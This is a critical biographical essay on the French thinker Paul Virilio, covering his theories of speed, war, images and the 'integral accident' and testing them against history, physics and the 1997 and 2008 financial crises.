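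His students also studied prisons. In 1975 the historian and philosopher Michel Foucault published *Discipline and Punish* (*Surveiller et punir*), with a famous chapter on the panopticon, a prison in which one guard can watch every cell. Virilio told Armitage that its illustrations came from "The Place of Detention", a thesis by his student Carthoux. Foucault's collaborator Jacques Donzelot had sat on the examination board, so the pictures could have reached Foucault through him. The claim rests on Virilio's word, with no confirmation from Donzelot, Carthoux or Foucault. Matching pictures would not prove it, because anyone could find old prison plans in the right library. Virilio spoke of "clear parallels" but left open whether there had been any influence.

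### Journals, Perec and a book series

Virilio became a writer largely through journals. He sat on the editorial board of *Esprit*, a review with Catholic roots, from 1969 to 1977. Droit summarises an idea Virilio developed there, that in a complex society somebody has to watch the watchers, and eventually there are so many layers that nobody can see how the whole system works, and it runs by itself. Virilio later said much the same about nuclear weapons.

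He also founded the review *Cause Commune* with the novelist Georges Perec, whose childhood the war had marked as deeply as his own. By Fabbri's account, both men saw May 1968 as a cultural event more than a political one, and its collapse left them wondering what to do next. They turned to what Perec called the "infra-ordinary", things so familiar that no newspaper reports them. Among other things, Virilio noted how buildings changed use, as when a church became a garage or a barracks became a museum.

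In 1974 Perec's *Species of Spaces* (*Espèces d'espaces*) was the first book in "L'Espace critique", a series Virilio edited for the Paris publisher Galilée. The ZKM says he became its editor in 1973, which may be the year he agreed to the role. It adds that he had already published his first philosophical essays, but his first book, *Bunker Archaeology*, came out in 1975. The series also included books by the sociologists Jean Duvignaud and Jean Baudrillard, and Galilée eventually published more than twenty of Virilio's thirty or so books.

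### Speed as power

In *Speed and Politics* (1977), Virilio set out dromology, the study of speed as a force in history and politics. The name comes from the Greek *dromos*, a race or running. He started from the idea that whoever moves faster can attack, escape or give orders before anybody else can respond. "If time is money, as they say, then speed is power," he told Armitage, citing cavalry, railways and navies as examples.

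Virilio was fascinated by the "fleet in being", a term he traced to the English admiral Herbert in the late seventeenth century. Such a fleet stays out of reach and avoids battle. Because it could appear off any coast on any day, the enemy has to guard every port and can never plan with confidence. Virilio credited this strategy with defeating Napoleon and Hitler, but this overlooks the armies that fought them across Russia. He is more persuasive about the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War. He wrote that German civilians took two years to feel it, but that its effects lasted long after the fighting stopped.

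Virilio then connected speed with class. He argued that every society is a pyramid in which the people at the top have the fastest transport and messages, and that the pyramid of wealth is a copy of the pyramid of speed. A nobleman had horses while his peasants walked, and today an executive flies while a cleaner waits for the night bus. In the book he applied this idea to whole populations, distinguishing those that could hope to reach the speeds their societies were accumulating from those whose slower vehicles closed off the world they lived in.

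The apparent match between the two pyramids doesn't show that speed produces wealth, since rich people can also buy speed. The faster side also doesn't always win. The Americans had helicopters and jets in Vietnam but lost the war two years before the book came out. Virilio called that war an exception to his rule that wars were getting shorter.

Virilio's largest claim was that there had been no industrial revolution, "only a 'dromocratic revolution'", meaning a revolution in the rule of speed. He thought Britain grew rich by building fast engines. Cotton mills also made their owners rich, though, without providing transport. Virilio could have replied that mills sped up spinning, but if every machine that saves time counts as a case of speed, it is hard to think of anything that could prove him wrong. The narrower claim, that historians had paid too little attention to transport and communication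 as sources of power, is easier to test.

Virilio also treated the state as a controller of movement. He saw speed limits as acts of government and police work as essentially highway surveillance. He warned that "the more speed increases, the faster freedom decreases", because faster travel needs more rules. A walker can wander about, but a train must keep to its track and an airliner to its corridor.

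### The shrinking time to decide

The last chapter of *Speed and Politics* is about nuclear war. In the early 1940s, Virilio wrote, Paris was six days from the border on foot, three hours by car and one hour by plane. By 1977 a missile could cross far greater distances in minutes. An army could once retreat and gain time by giving up ground, but ground no longer bought much time. He gave these figures for how long a government would have between the warning and the attack:

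| Date | Situation | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Normal warning before the Cuban missile crisis | 15 minutes |
| 1962 | With Soviet missiles in Cuba | 30 seconds |
| 1972 | Ballistic missiles | 10 minutes |
| 1972 | Satellite weapons | 2 minutes |
| Expected | Future weapons | Less than 1 minute |

Virilio reasoned that a head of state needs time to hear the warning, judge whether it is real and choose a reply. Without enough time, the leader must either let junior officers fire or hand the decision to a computer. Politicians would then lose the decision to go to war because of the weapons meant to protect them. Virilio argued that the real purpose of the arms agreement Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow in 1972 was to keep a human being in charge, and that the number of missiles mattered less.

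He repeated the forecast in *Le Monde* on 7 September 1981, in an interview that Droit's obituary reprints. He said that the decision to fire was then a matter of a few minutes, and that below one minute the head of state would decide nothing. He found it strange that nobody dared to talk about this.

The figures show less of a trend than they seem to, because they compare different weapons in different places, and the normal warning fell only from fifteen minutes to ten in a decade. The thirty seconds for Cuba cannot be a flight time, because a missile from there would have needed several minutes to reach Washington. It makes sense only as the time left after detection, since American early-warning radars mostly faced north. A ballistic missile's useful speed is also limited, because above a certain speed it goes into orbit instead of coming down. An intercontinental missile still takes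 about half an hour. Virilio expected lasers to remove this limit.

The submarines he described in the same book raise a more serious objection. A government with missiles hidden at sea can absorb an attack and answer it the next day, so it doesn't have to decide before the first warheads land. The danger he described is greatest for a country that fears losing its weapons, or its leaders, in the first strike. Even so, ten minutes is very little time to find out whether a radar is faulty, and his argument requires only that the time be too short for proper thought. Illuminations' *Virilio, War, and Technology* draws the same conclusion about politics in general, which loses its time for deliberation when it takes place through media and information circuits.

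### Images as ammunition

In *War and Cinema* (*Guerre et cinéma*, 1984), Virilio moved from the speed of weapons to what soldiers can see. He used the term "logistics of perception" for an army's need to supply the front with images as well as shells and fuel. In The Seventh Art's *Excerpts from Paul Virilio's War and Cinema* (2012), he traces military observation from the watch-tower through the balloon and the reconnaissance aircraft to the satellite. He finds in all of them the principle he had seen on a smaller scale in the bunker slits, "the eye's function being the function of a weapon".

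Virilio illustrated this with an example from the First World War. Gunners began the war with maps on which officers marked targets and heights, but shelling destroyed the landmarks, so the maps no longer matched the ground. Aircrews then had to photograph the front from above, and staff officers laid the prints side by side to show gunners where to fire in a landscape that changed every few days. Virilio had done this kind of work himself as a conscript.

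After the Gulf War of 1991, in which pilots watched their targets through cameras on the missiles, friends who had not understood the book told Virilio that they now did. He complained to Armitage that they were seven years late.

*The Vision Machine* (*La machine de vision*, 1988) extends the same history to machines that see with nobody watching. Virilio was alarmed by cameras connected to computers that recognise what is in front of them and act. He called this "vision without a gaze". Ordinary surveillance cameras worried him little, because a guard sits behind them. *Temporal Imaging, Reality TV, and The Vision Machine* connects artificial intelligence with his idea of a viewpoint split between people and computers.

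Virilio's example was the cruise missile. For most of its flight it measures the ground by radar and compares the result with a stored map. He said that near the end it films the target and chooses which window or bunker door to enter. This overstated what the missiles of 1988 could do. Their cameras compared the ground with stored pictures to correct the missile's position and did not pick out windows. When Armitage objected that people still build and launch such machines for their own purposes, Virilio first answered that "nobody is there" and then conceded, "Well, ultimately, yes, of course". The concession matters because somebody has chosen the target and can be held responsible for it. But Virilio had correctly noticed that this person no longer has to be looking when the missile arrives.

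### Readers in English, and Deleuze and Guattari

Virilio reached English-speaking readers with *Pure War* (1983), a book that he "did not exactly write", according to Wark in *How Philosopher Paul Virilio (1932–2018) Spoke to an Age of Acceleration*. Sylvère Lotringer, the founder of the American publisher Semiotext(e), interviewed him at length and turned the conversations into the book. Wark calls this an act of friendship. It was probably also a good introduction, since an interviewer can ask what a word means, and Virilio rarely explains himself in his own books. Mark Polizzotti's English translation of *Speed & Politics* followed in June 1986.

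Virilio used "pure war" to mean nuclear deterrence. The war never takes place, but preparing for it absorbs science and industry for decades, and he counted satellites and the internet among the results. Since there was no invader to resist, as there had been in occupied France, he opposed the people who were inventing the weapons. The interviews also cover subjects other than nuclear weapons. Bookforum highlights his remark that fifteen thousand people died on French roads each year almost unnoticed, which he took as a sign that politicians no longer used public mourning to hold a society together.

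He already had two well-known readers in France, Guattari and the philosopher Gilles Deleuze. They discussed *Speed and Politics* and his earlier *Essai sur l'insécurité du territoire* (1976) in *A Thousand Plateaus* (*Mille plateaux*, 1980), when writing about nomads, armies and the state. Virilio counted 27 references to his work there and remarked, "That's not nothing." But he told Armitage that all three had converged on the same ideas, and he did not claim to have influenced the other two.

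Deleuze made more specific use of Virilio in a lecture on Foucault on 8 April 1986. Foucault had described modern societies as confining people in prisons, schools and factories to discipline them. Virilio objected that the police mainly control people on the move, so the highway is a better model than the cell. Deleuze later developed this idea in his essay on "societies of control", though he insisted that Foucault had anticipated it. This is better evidence of influence than the 27 references, because one can trace a particular idea from Virilio's book to Deleuze's essay.

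### The quarrel over physics

Virilio's borrowings from science got a much worse reception from the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont. Their book *Impostures intellectuelles*, published in France in 1997, accused a number of well-known French thinkers of using scientific terms they did not understand. The English version, *Fashionable Nonsense*, gave Virilio a chapter of his own and described his science as "monumental confusions and wild fantasies". Sokal and Bricmont added that they sympathised with many of his political and social views.

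Sokal and Bricmont correctly identify an error in *Open Sky* (*La vitesse de libération*, 1995), among their other examples. Virilio wrote there that physicists call acceleration and deceleration positive and negative velocities. If a car brakes from 30 metres per second to 20 over five seconds, its acceleration is minus two metres per second squared, but its velocity stays positive because it is still going forwards. A negative velocity would mean that the car was reversing. The mistake is awkward because Virilio had been writing about speed for twenty years.

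They are a little less fair about *The Lost Dimension* (*L'espace critique*, 1984), where Virilio calls mass times velocity the "logistic equation". They point out that the logistic equation describes population growth and that mass times velocity is momentum. Virilio almost certainly had military logistics in mind. He also knew the correct term, because in *Speed and Politics* he had defined "quantity of movement", the French name for momentum, as mass times velocity. But he wrote that the equation physically describes his "dromospheric space", and a pun on logistics does not justify that claim.

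In November 1997, Virilio gave something like an answer to Sokal and Bricmont, though Armitage, who was interviewing him, had not asked about them. He said he meant "Not the physicists' relativity, but our relativity". People live relativity, he said, through mobile phones, live television and supersonic flights, which change their sense of what is near and far.

This defence is reasonable for some passages. A phenomenologist may describe how a telephone call makes a distant person seem present, and no physicist can refute the description. But Virilio went beyond lived experience. In the same interview he said that instant communication shrinks the world to nothing, and called this "an effect of relativity". A caller hardly notices the distance because a radio signal could circle the Earth in about 0.13 seconds. The signal's speed and the Earth's size explain this without Einstein's theory.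 The defence also fails wherever Virilio tells his readers what physicists say, as he did about acceleration. Fabbri dismisses the whole attack as laughable but does not defend any of the passages.

Virilio's better arguments, however, don't depend on his use of relativity. A reader can check the warning times for a nuclear attack against the range of a missile and the position of a radar, and his account of aerial photography is military history.

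### The criticism prize and housing for the poor

In 1987 Virilio received a national prize for architectural criticism. Literariness calls it a prize for architecture, but Fabbri and the ZKM both specify criticism, which is more likely because he had given up building almost twenty years earlier.

By then he had lost much of his faith in politics. When Armitage's students asked, through Armitage, what they should do about the military-industrial complex, Virilio called himself "a disappointed man of the left". He had campaigned against the atomic bomb and joined left-wing movements in 1968, but he thought that political parties lagged far behind technology. He said the only action left to him was in the city, with homeless people, travellers and those who had lost their livelihoods to automation.

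Virilio dated his association with Abbé Pierre, a priest famous for campaigning for the homeless, to his conversion in 1950. In 1992 he joined the High Committee for the Housing of Disadvantaged People, an official body under Louis Besson, and served with Abbé Pierre for three years. He credited Presidents Mitterrand and Chirac with setting up the committee, although Chirac did not become president until 1995. He had also belonged to private housing associations, most of them Christian, since about 1982, and he kept working with such groups in Paris after he retired from teaching.

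## From speed to the accident, 1979 to 2018

Virilio later dated his interest in accidents to 1979, when a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. He told *Le Monde* in October 2008 that he had spoken at the time of an "original accident", meaning one that people bring on themselves through their inventions. Armitage (2008) circulated the interview in English as *Paul Virilio on the Financial Crisis*. Virilio was recalling this nearly thirty years later, and when he set out the idea in the early 1980s, he talked about Aristotle, light and railways rather than reactors. Chernobyl didn't prompt the idea, because he had been making the argument for several years when that reactor exploded on 26 April 1986.

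### Turning Aristotle round

For Aristotle, a substance is a thing that exists in its own right, such as a man or a horse. An accident is something that is true of a substance but need not be, such as the man's being pale. Aristotle also used the word for a chance event, as when somebody digs a hole for a plant and finds treasure. He held that there can be no science of accidents, because science deals with what happens always or usually.

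Virilio reversed this in the 1981 interview where he also discussed nuclear decisions. In the passage that Droit reprints, he said that in modern times the only science is that of the accident, which takes priority over every substance. He meant that matter was losing its value to energy and light and that the world was turning into a spectacle, and was not yet using "accident" to mean crashes.

By *Pure War* (1983), Virilio was using "accident" to mean crashes. He said in the book that the accident was becoming necessary and the substance contingent, and that whoever invented the boat also invented the shipwreck. *Algorithmic Catastrophe*, an article in the journal *Parrhesia*, points out that he was drawing on both of Aristotle's meanings of the word, a property and a chance event. He needed both because he wanted to treat a derailment as a property of the railway.

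Suppose that each train journey has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a derailment. The chance of at least one derailment is about 63 per cent after a million journeys and over 99.99 per cent after ten million. Aristotle is right that no particular train had to derail, but Virilio is right that a railway will almost certainly have a derailment if it runs enough trains. If better signals cut the risk to one in a hundred million, however, the chance of a derailment in ten million journeys falls below 10 per cent. That difference matters a great deal to passengers, but Virilio's formula does not distinguish a safe railway from a dangerous one.

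### A museum of accidents

Virilio wrote *The Museum of Accidents* for the opening of a large science museum at La Villette in Paris in March 1986. The magazine *Art Press* published the article in April. In it, he complained that curators polished the brass on old steam engines and hid the failures, as if science advanced by concealing its mistakes.

Virilio wanted visitors to see things at the moment they broke, through high-speed film and computer images. He thought a room full of wreckage would only attract morbid curiosity. His model was the simulator, which lets people experience a rare failure before it happens to them. He said that we should expose the accident in order not to be exposed to it, playing on the French verb *exposer*, which means both to exhibit and to put at risk.

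His main example was the space shuttle Challenger, which had broken up in January in front of a huge television audience. Virilio blamed complacency at NASA and said the real accident was that such a jumble of old and new technologies had ever left the ground. The official inquiry's report in June supported his charge of complacency. It found that a seal in one of the boosters had failed, and that managers had gone ahead with the launch although engineers had warned them about the cold.

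Virilio's article on the museum of accidents leads the reader to imagine a building with accidents inside, then ends by revealing that the museum already exists and is television. He explained this trick to Wilson in *Cyberwar, God And Television*, an interview of October 1994. When he wrote the article, he had just watched the news of 18 February 1986, which showed a 180-metre building in a Paris suburb reduced to rubble in eight seconds. That was a planned demolition, so he was already using the word "accident" for deliberate acts. By 1994 he had extended the word further, calling virtual reality an accident of reality itself because the virtual world might one day prevail over the real one.

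### From the shipwreck to the general accident

Virilio summarized the argument when he met Armitage in November 1997. He said that every invention brings its own accident, but people look at the machine and ignore its consequences. The accidents of ships, trains and planes are local. When the Titanic sank, for example, passengers on other ships were not harmed.

Virilio thought vehicle accidents stayed local because vehicles travelled at relative speeds, each faster or slower than some other. Electronic signals travel at the speed of light, which nothing can exceed, and cross the Earth almost instantly. A fault in a network of such signals could therefore affect every part of it at the same time. He called this a general accident, and an "integral" one when it included all other accidents. His examples were a stock-market collapse, a computer virus, nuclear war and the leak at Chernobyl.

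Chernobyl doesn't fit this account. The wind carried the radioactive cloud, and about two days passed before workers at a Swedish power station detected it. Plague likewise crossed continents at the pace of ships and caravans. An accident can spread far without moving fast, so Virilio needed another reason to think that the speed of light had changed the nature of accidents.

The stock market was a better example. Virilio told Armitage that what had happened in Asia a few weeks earlier was an integral accident, then corrected himself to "almost". He said a very small event could change everything because price quotations and automatic trading instantly spread and strengthened any trend.

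The crisis had begun on 2 July 1997, when Thailand stopped defending its currency, the baht, and let it fall. Many Thai companies had borrowed in dollars. At the old rate of about 25 baht to the dollar, a company that owed a million dollars needed 25 million baht to repay it. At 40 baht to the dollar it needed 40 million, although its Thai customers were paying no more than before. Some companies could not pay, which put their banks in trouble. Foreign lenders, unsure whether borrowers in Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea were in the same position, then withdrew money from those countries too. South Korea asked for international help only in late November, more than four months after the baht fell.

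Traders could send orders across the world in seconds throughout this period, yet the crisis took months to spread. Its path depended on who owed money to whom and which countries looked alike to nervous lenders.

In a simple model, the links between companies determine whether failures die out, and speed determines how soon. If each failed company brings down half of another on average, one failure leads to a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the average total never exceeds two. If each brings down two others, the tenth round alone has 1,024 failures. Both results are the same whether a round lasts a second or a month.

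Speed does matter when a central bank is trying to break the chain, because it needs time to find out who is in trouble and lend to them. On 27 October 1997 the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading for half an hour after a steep fall, under a rule adopted after the 1987 crash. Prices dropped further when trading resumed, and the exchange closed early. The next day prices recovered more than half of the loss. The overnight delay may have calmed people when the half-hour halt had not, though one day's trading is weak evidence of this.

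Interconnection therefore explains most of the Asian crisis, and speed helps to explain why the crisis was hard to stop. Virilio had made the same point about speed twenty years earlier, when writing about nuclear warnings, and his account of financial crashes would have been stronger if he had used it.

### The Information Bomb

He was a little more careful in *The Information Bomb* (*La bombe informatique*, 1998), where he wrote that a stock-market crash "could be" the symptom of an accident of general interactivity. He took the image of the bomb from a remark he attributed to Einstein, that there were three bombs: atomic, information and population. Some chapters had first appeared in German, Swiss and Austrian newspapers, which may be why the book moves quickly from one news story to the next.

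Its main argument is that geography is coming to an end. Distance used to slow the spread of disturbances from one society to another, but now each society reacts at once to what the others do, and the others react in turn. Virilio also told a story about the Los Angeles police, who had been able to watch drug dealers in a few known districts until the dealers bought mobile phones. The phones connected the city but also spread its risks, because dealers could now meet customers anywhere.

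He also worried that machines would let people avoid responsibility. In September 1996 Bob Dent, who had cancer, became the first person to die under a new assisted-dying law in Australia's Northern Territory, and he had to confirm his decision on a computer. Virilio thought the computer absolved both the doctor and the patient, and compared it to a Cold War machine that could start a nuclear war by itself. The comparison is unfair because Dent made the choice himself, more than once, whereas nobody would have asked the victims of such a war.

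### The exhibition in Paris

Virilio had worked on exhibitions with the Fondation Cartier, a contemporary art foundation, since 1988. From 29 November 2002 to 30 March 2003, the foundation showed "Unknown Quantity" in Paris, an exhibition about accidents that he conceived and Leanne Sacramone curated. The French title, *Ce qui arrive*, means "what happens", which is close to the meaning of the Latin root of "accident".

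Fondation Cartier's *Unknown Quantity* describes two massive works on the ground floor, an installation by the architect Lebbeus Woods and a sculpture by Nancy Rubins, that both suggested hanging or falling. Downstairs, visitors watched artists' films and old television footage. The catalogue included 310 colour pictures, seven new texts by Virilio, and his conversation with Svetlana Alexievich, who had collected testimony from Chernobyl survivors.

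In his foreword, Virilio called the exhibition a "prefiguration" of the future Museum of the Accident. He wrote that the twentieth century had mass-produced accidents along with its goods, from the Titanic to the explosion at a chemical plant in Toulouse in 2001. He also wanted room for happy accidents, such as strokes of luck. He aimed to get some distance from the horrors that television repeated until nobody felt anything.

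In another of the catalogue texts, Virilio cited the insurance company Swiss Re as evidence that the danger was growing. Swiss Re had reported that man-made disasters accounted for 70 per cent of the damage in its annual survey, after a decade in which natural disasters had caused more. He took this as proof that industrial society produces risk. But the man-made share could rise simply because there were fewer storms and earthquakes that year, so the figure doesn't show that man-made disasters had become worse.

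The artist Joseph Nechvatal, who had lived near the ruins of the World Trade Center, hated the show. Visitors coming downstairs first saw a large projection of Tony Oursler's film of the smoking wreckage. Nearby were images of the attack, some filmed by Moira Tierney from a roof in Brooklyn and others from a live web camera that Wolfgang Staehle had set up. In his review, *Joseph Nechvatal on "Ce qui arrive" / "Unknown Quantity"*, Nechvatal called it irresponsible to put the attack in a museum of accidents, since "it was no accident". He also thought the exhibition romanticized ruins, which Virilio had warned against in 1986.

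Virilio knew that the attack was deliberate. In the foreword he accused the hijackers of creating a fatal confusion between attack and accident by using an ordinary airliner as a bomb. Yet some years later he told Dumoucel that 11 September was "not an event, it's an accident". Calling it an accident weakens his theory that the crash comes with the invention. A plane can crash because it is a heavy object high above the ground, but somebody has to decide to fly it into a tower.

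The permanent museum never opened. Steve Redhead, who edited a 2004 anthology of Virilio's writings, reports that Virilio had earlier hoped to set one up in Japan. In 2008 Virilio still said he would like to see the museum one day. Radio Ecoshock says the plan for Paris "did not happen".

### Later books and the crash of 2008

In 1997 Virilio told Armitage that he was preparing a book on the integral accident for the year 2000. It never appeared under that name. *The Original Accident* (*L'Accident originel*, 2005) came closest and reworked much of the exhibition catalogue. In *The University of Disaster* (*L'Université du désastre*, 2007) he proposed another institution, where scholars would face the damage that successful science had done. He also asked for a Ministry of Temporal Planning and wanted the night made a world heritage site. Fabbri says in *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018* that Virilio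 meant such proposals to annoy people and made them with some irony.

Around 2010 Virilio was writing a book against the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and he told Dumoucel about lawsuits from people who feared it would create a black hole. He asked where the limits of experimentation lay if a failed experiment could destroy more than the laboratory. The question is a good one, but the collider is a weak example, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth with greater energies for billions of years without destroying it.

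Virilio considered the financial crisis his best example of an integral accident. The Asian crisis had been "almost" one, and he called this one perfect. Droit's obituary dates Virilio's interview about the crisis to February 2009, but Armitage was already circulating the translation in October 2008, a few weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. When his interviewers objected that a crash kills nobody, Virilio replied that the victims were the hundreds of thousands of people who would lose their homes. He also feared that states would go bankrupt once they had rescued the banks, and Greece came close to bankruptcy in 2010.

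Virilio thought the 2008 financial crisis had spread through emotion as well as money, because television and the internet made people worldwide afraid at the same moment. In Armitage's *In the Cities of the Beyond* (2009), he called acceleration one of the crisis's key causes. He said that the first bankers had been horsemen, and that economists were still studying how wealth accumulates when they should have been studying how fast it moves.

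But Virilio traced the crisis to American mortgages that borrowers could not afford, which lenders had built up over several years. Banks had combined the loans and sold shares in them to other banks, so a family's missed payments in Florida could hurt a lender in Germany. Fast trading made the worst weeks of 2008 more frightening, but slower trading would not have made the loans sounder. As in Asia, the links between debts explain more of the crisis than the speed of trading does.

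### "Catastrophic, not catastrophist"

Redhead took the theory of the accident seriously but thought Virilio had left it undeveloped and wrote too generally for a sociologist to make much use of it. He preferred to regard Virilio as an artist, and noticed a ghoulish side to his fascination with disasters. Redhead would have explained 11 September by examining what caused the failures in the intelligence services, airport security and air defence. The criticism is fair, because Virilio could say that every airline will have a crash but not why one airline has more crashes than another.

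The German sociologist Ulrich Beck worked on a similar subject and had a more developed theory. In *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986, he described modern dangers that national borders don't protect against. Armitage, in *Remembering Paul Virilio*, suggests that Beck's book is now mainly of historical interest, while Virilio's thought has yet to have its full effect. But Armitage admired Virilio and corresponded with him, and social scientists who want something they can apply may well prefer Beck.

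Droit complained that Virilio never explained what should replace the present world, or how to bring the change about. Virilio offered little guidance. When Dumoucel asked whether she should throw her laptop out of the window, he answered that this was not a question for individuals. He also rejected the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back from actions that might do serious harm, because he thought it allowed the propaganda of progress to continue in disguise. He wanted responsibility "at the highest level" instead, but did not say who should exercise it.

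Virilio had one practical idea, which was to study accidents in public. Air-crash investigators already do this. They reconstruct the failure, publish their findings and recommend changes, and flying has become much safer over the decades. Their reports are closer than television to the museum of accidents he proposed, and they suggest that his remedy can work when it has funding and a narrow task.

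Virilio disliked being taken for a prophet of doom. He told Armitage in 1997 that his view of technology was "catastrophic, not catastrophist", explaining that he had seen cities razed and lived through total war. He meant that he started from disasters that had happened and was not wishing for new ones. The distinction is reasonable, but in the same answer he said that only an integral ecological accident could stop technical modernity, and that in a way he was forecasting it. He was more consistent in 2008, when he called belief in inevitable chaos a kind of intellectual arrogance. He liked to quote a line he credited to Churchill about the optimist who sees an opportunity behind every calamity. Droit accepts this defence and says that Virilio wanted to wake people up rather than frighten them.

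### La Rochelle

After retiring, Virilio moved to La Rochelle, a port on the Atlantic coast. He had once driven a Jaguar at more than 200 kilometres an hour with Claude Parent, but by the time Dumoucel visited he had no car, television, computer or mobile phone. He kept a landline and sometimes listened to the radio. He met her at the station and took her to the town aquarium to talk. He sent Armitage letters, postcards and Christmas cards, signing off "Vive la Vie!" ("long live life").

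He continued to plan exhibitions. "Native Land", which he made with the photographer Raymond Depardon, opened at the Fondation Cartier in November 2008. It dealt with people who had to leave their homes and included an installation that mapped human migration.

Virilio died of cardiac arrest on 10 September 2018, aged 86. He died in Paris, according to the Fondation Cartier. His family buried him privately on 17 September and announced his death the next day. Droit thought the delay suited a man who distrusted haste and spectacle.

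In 2026 Shahnaz Bashir and Andy Owen each published an essay that applied Virilio's ideas to the race to build artificial intelligence. Virilio had provided a basis for this in *The Information Bomb*, where he wrote that science had left the nuclear arms race only to enter another, for extreme performance in robotics and genetic engineering.
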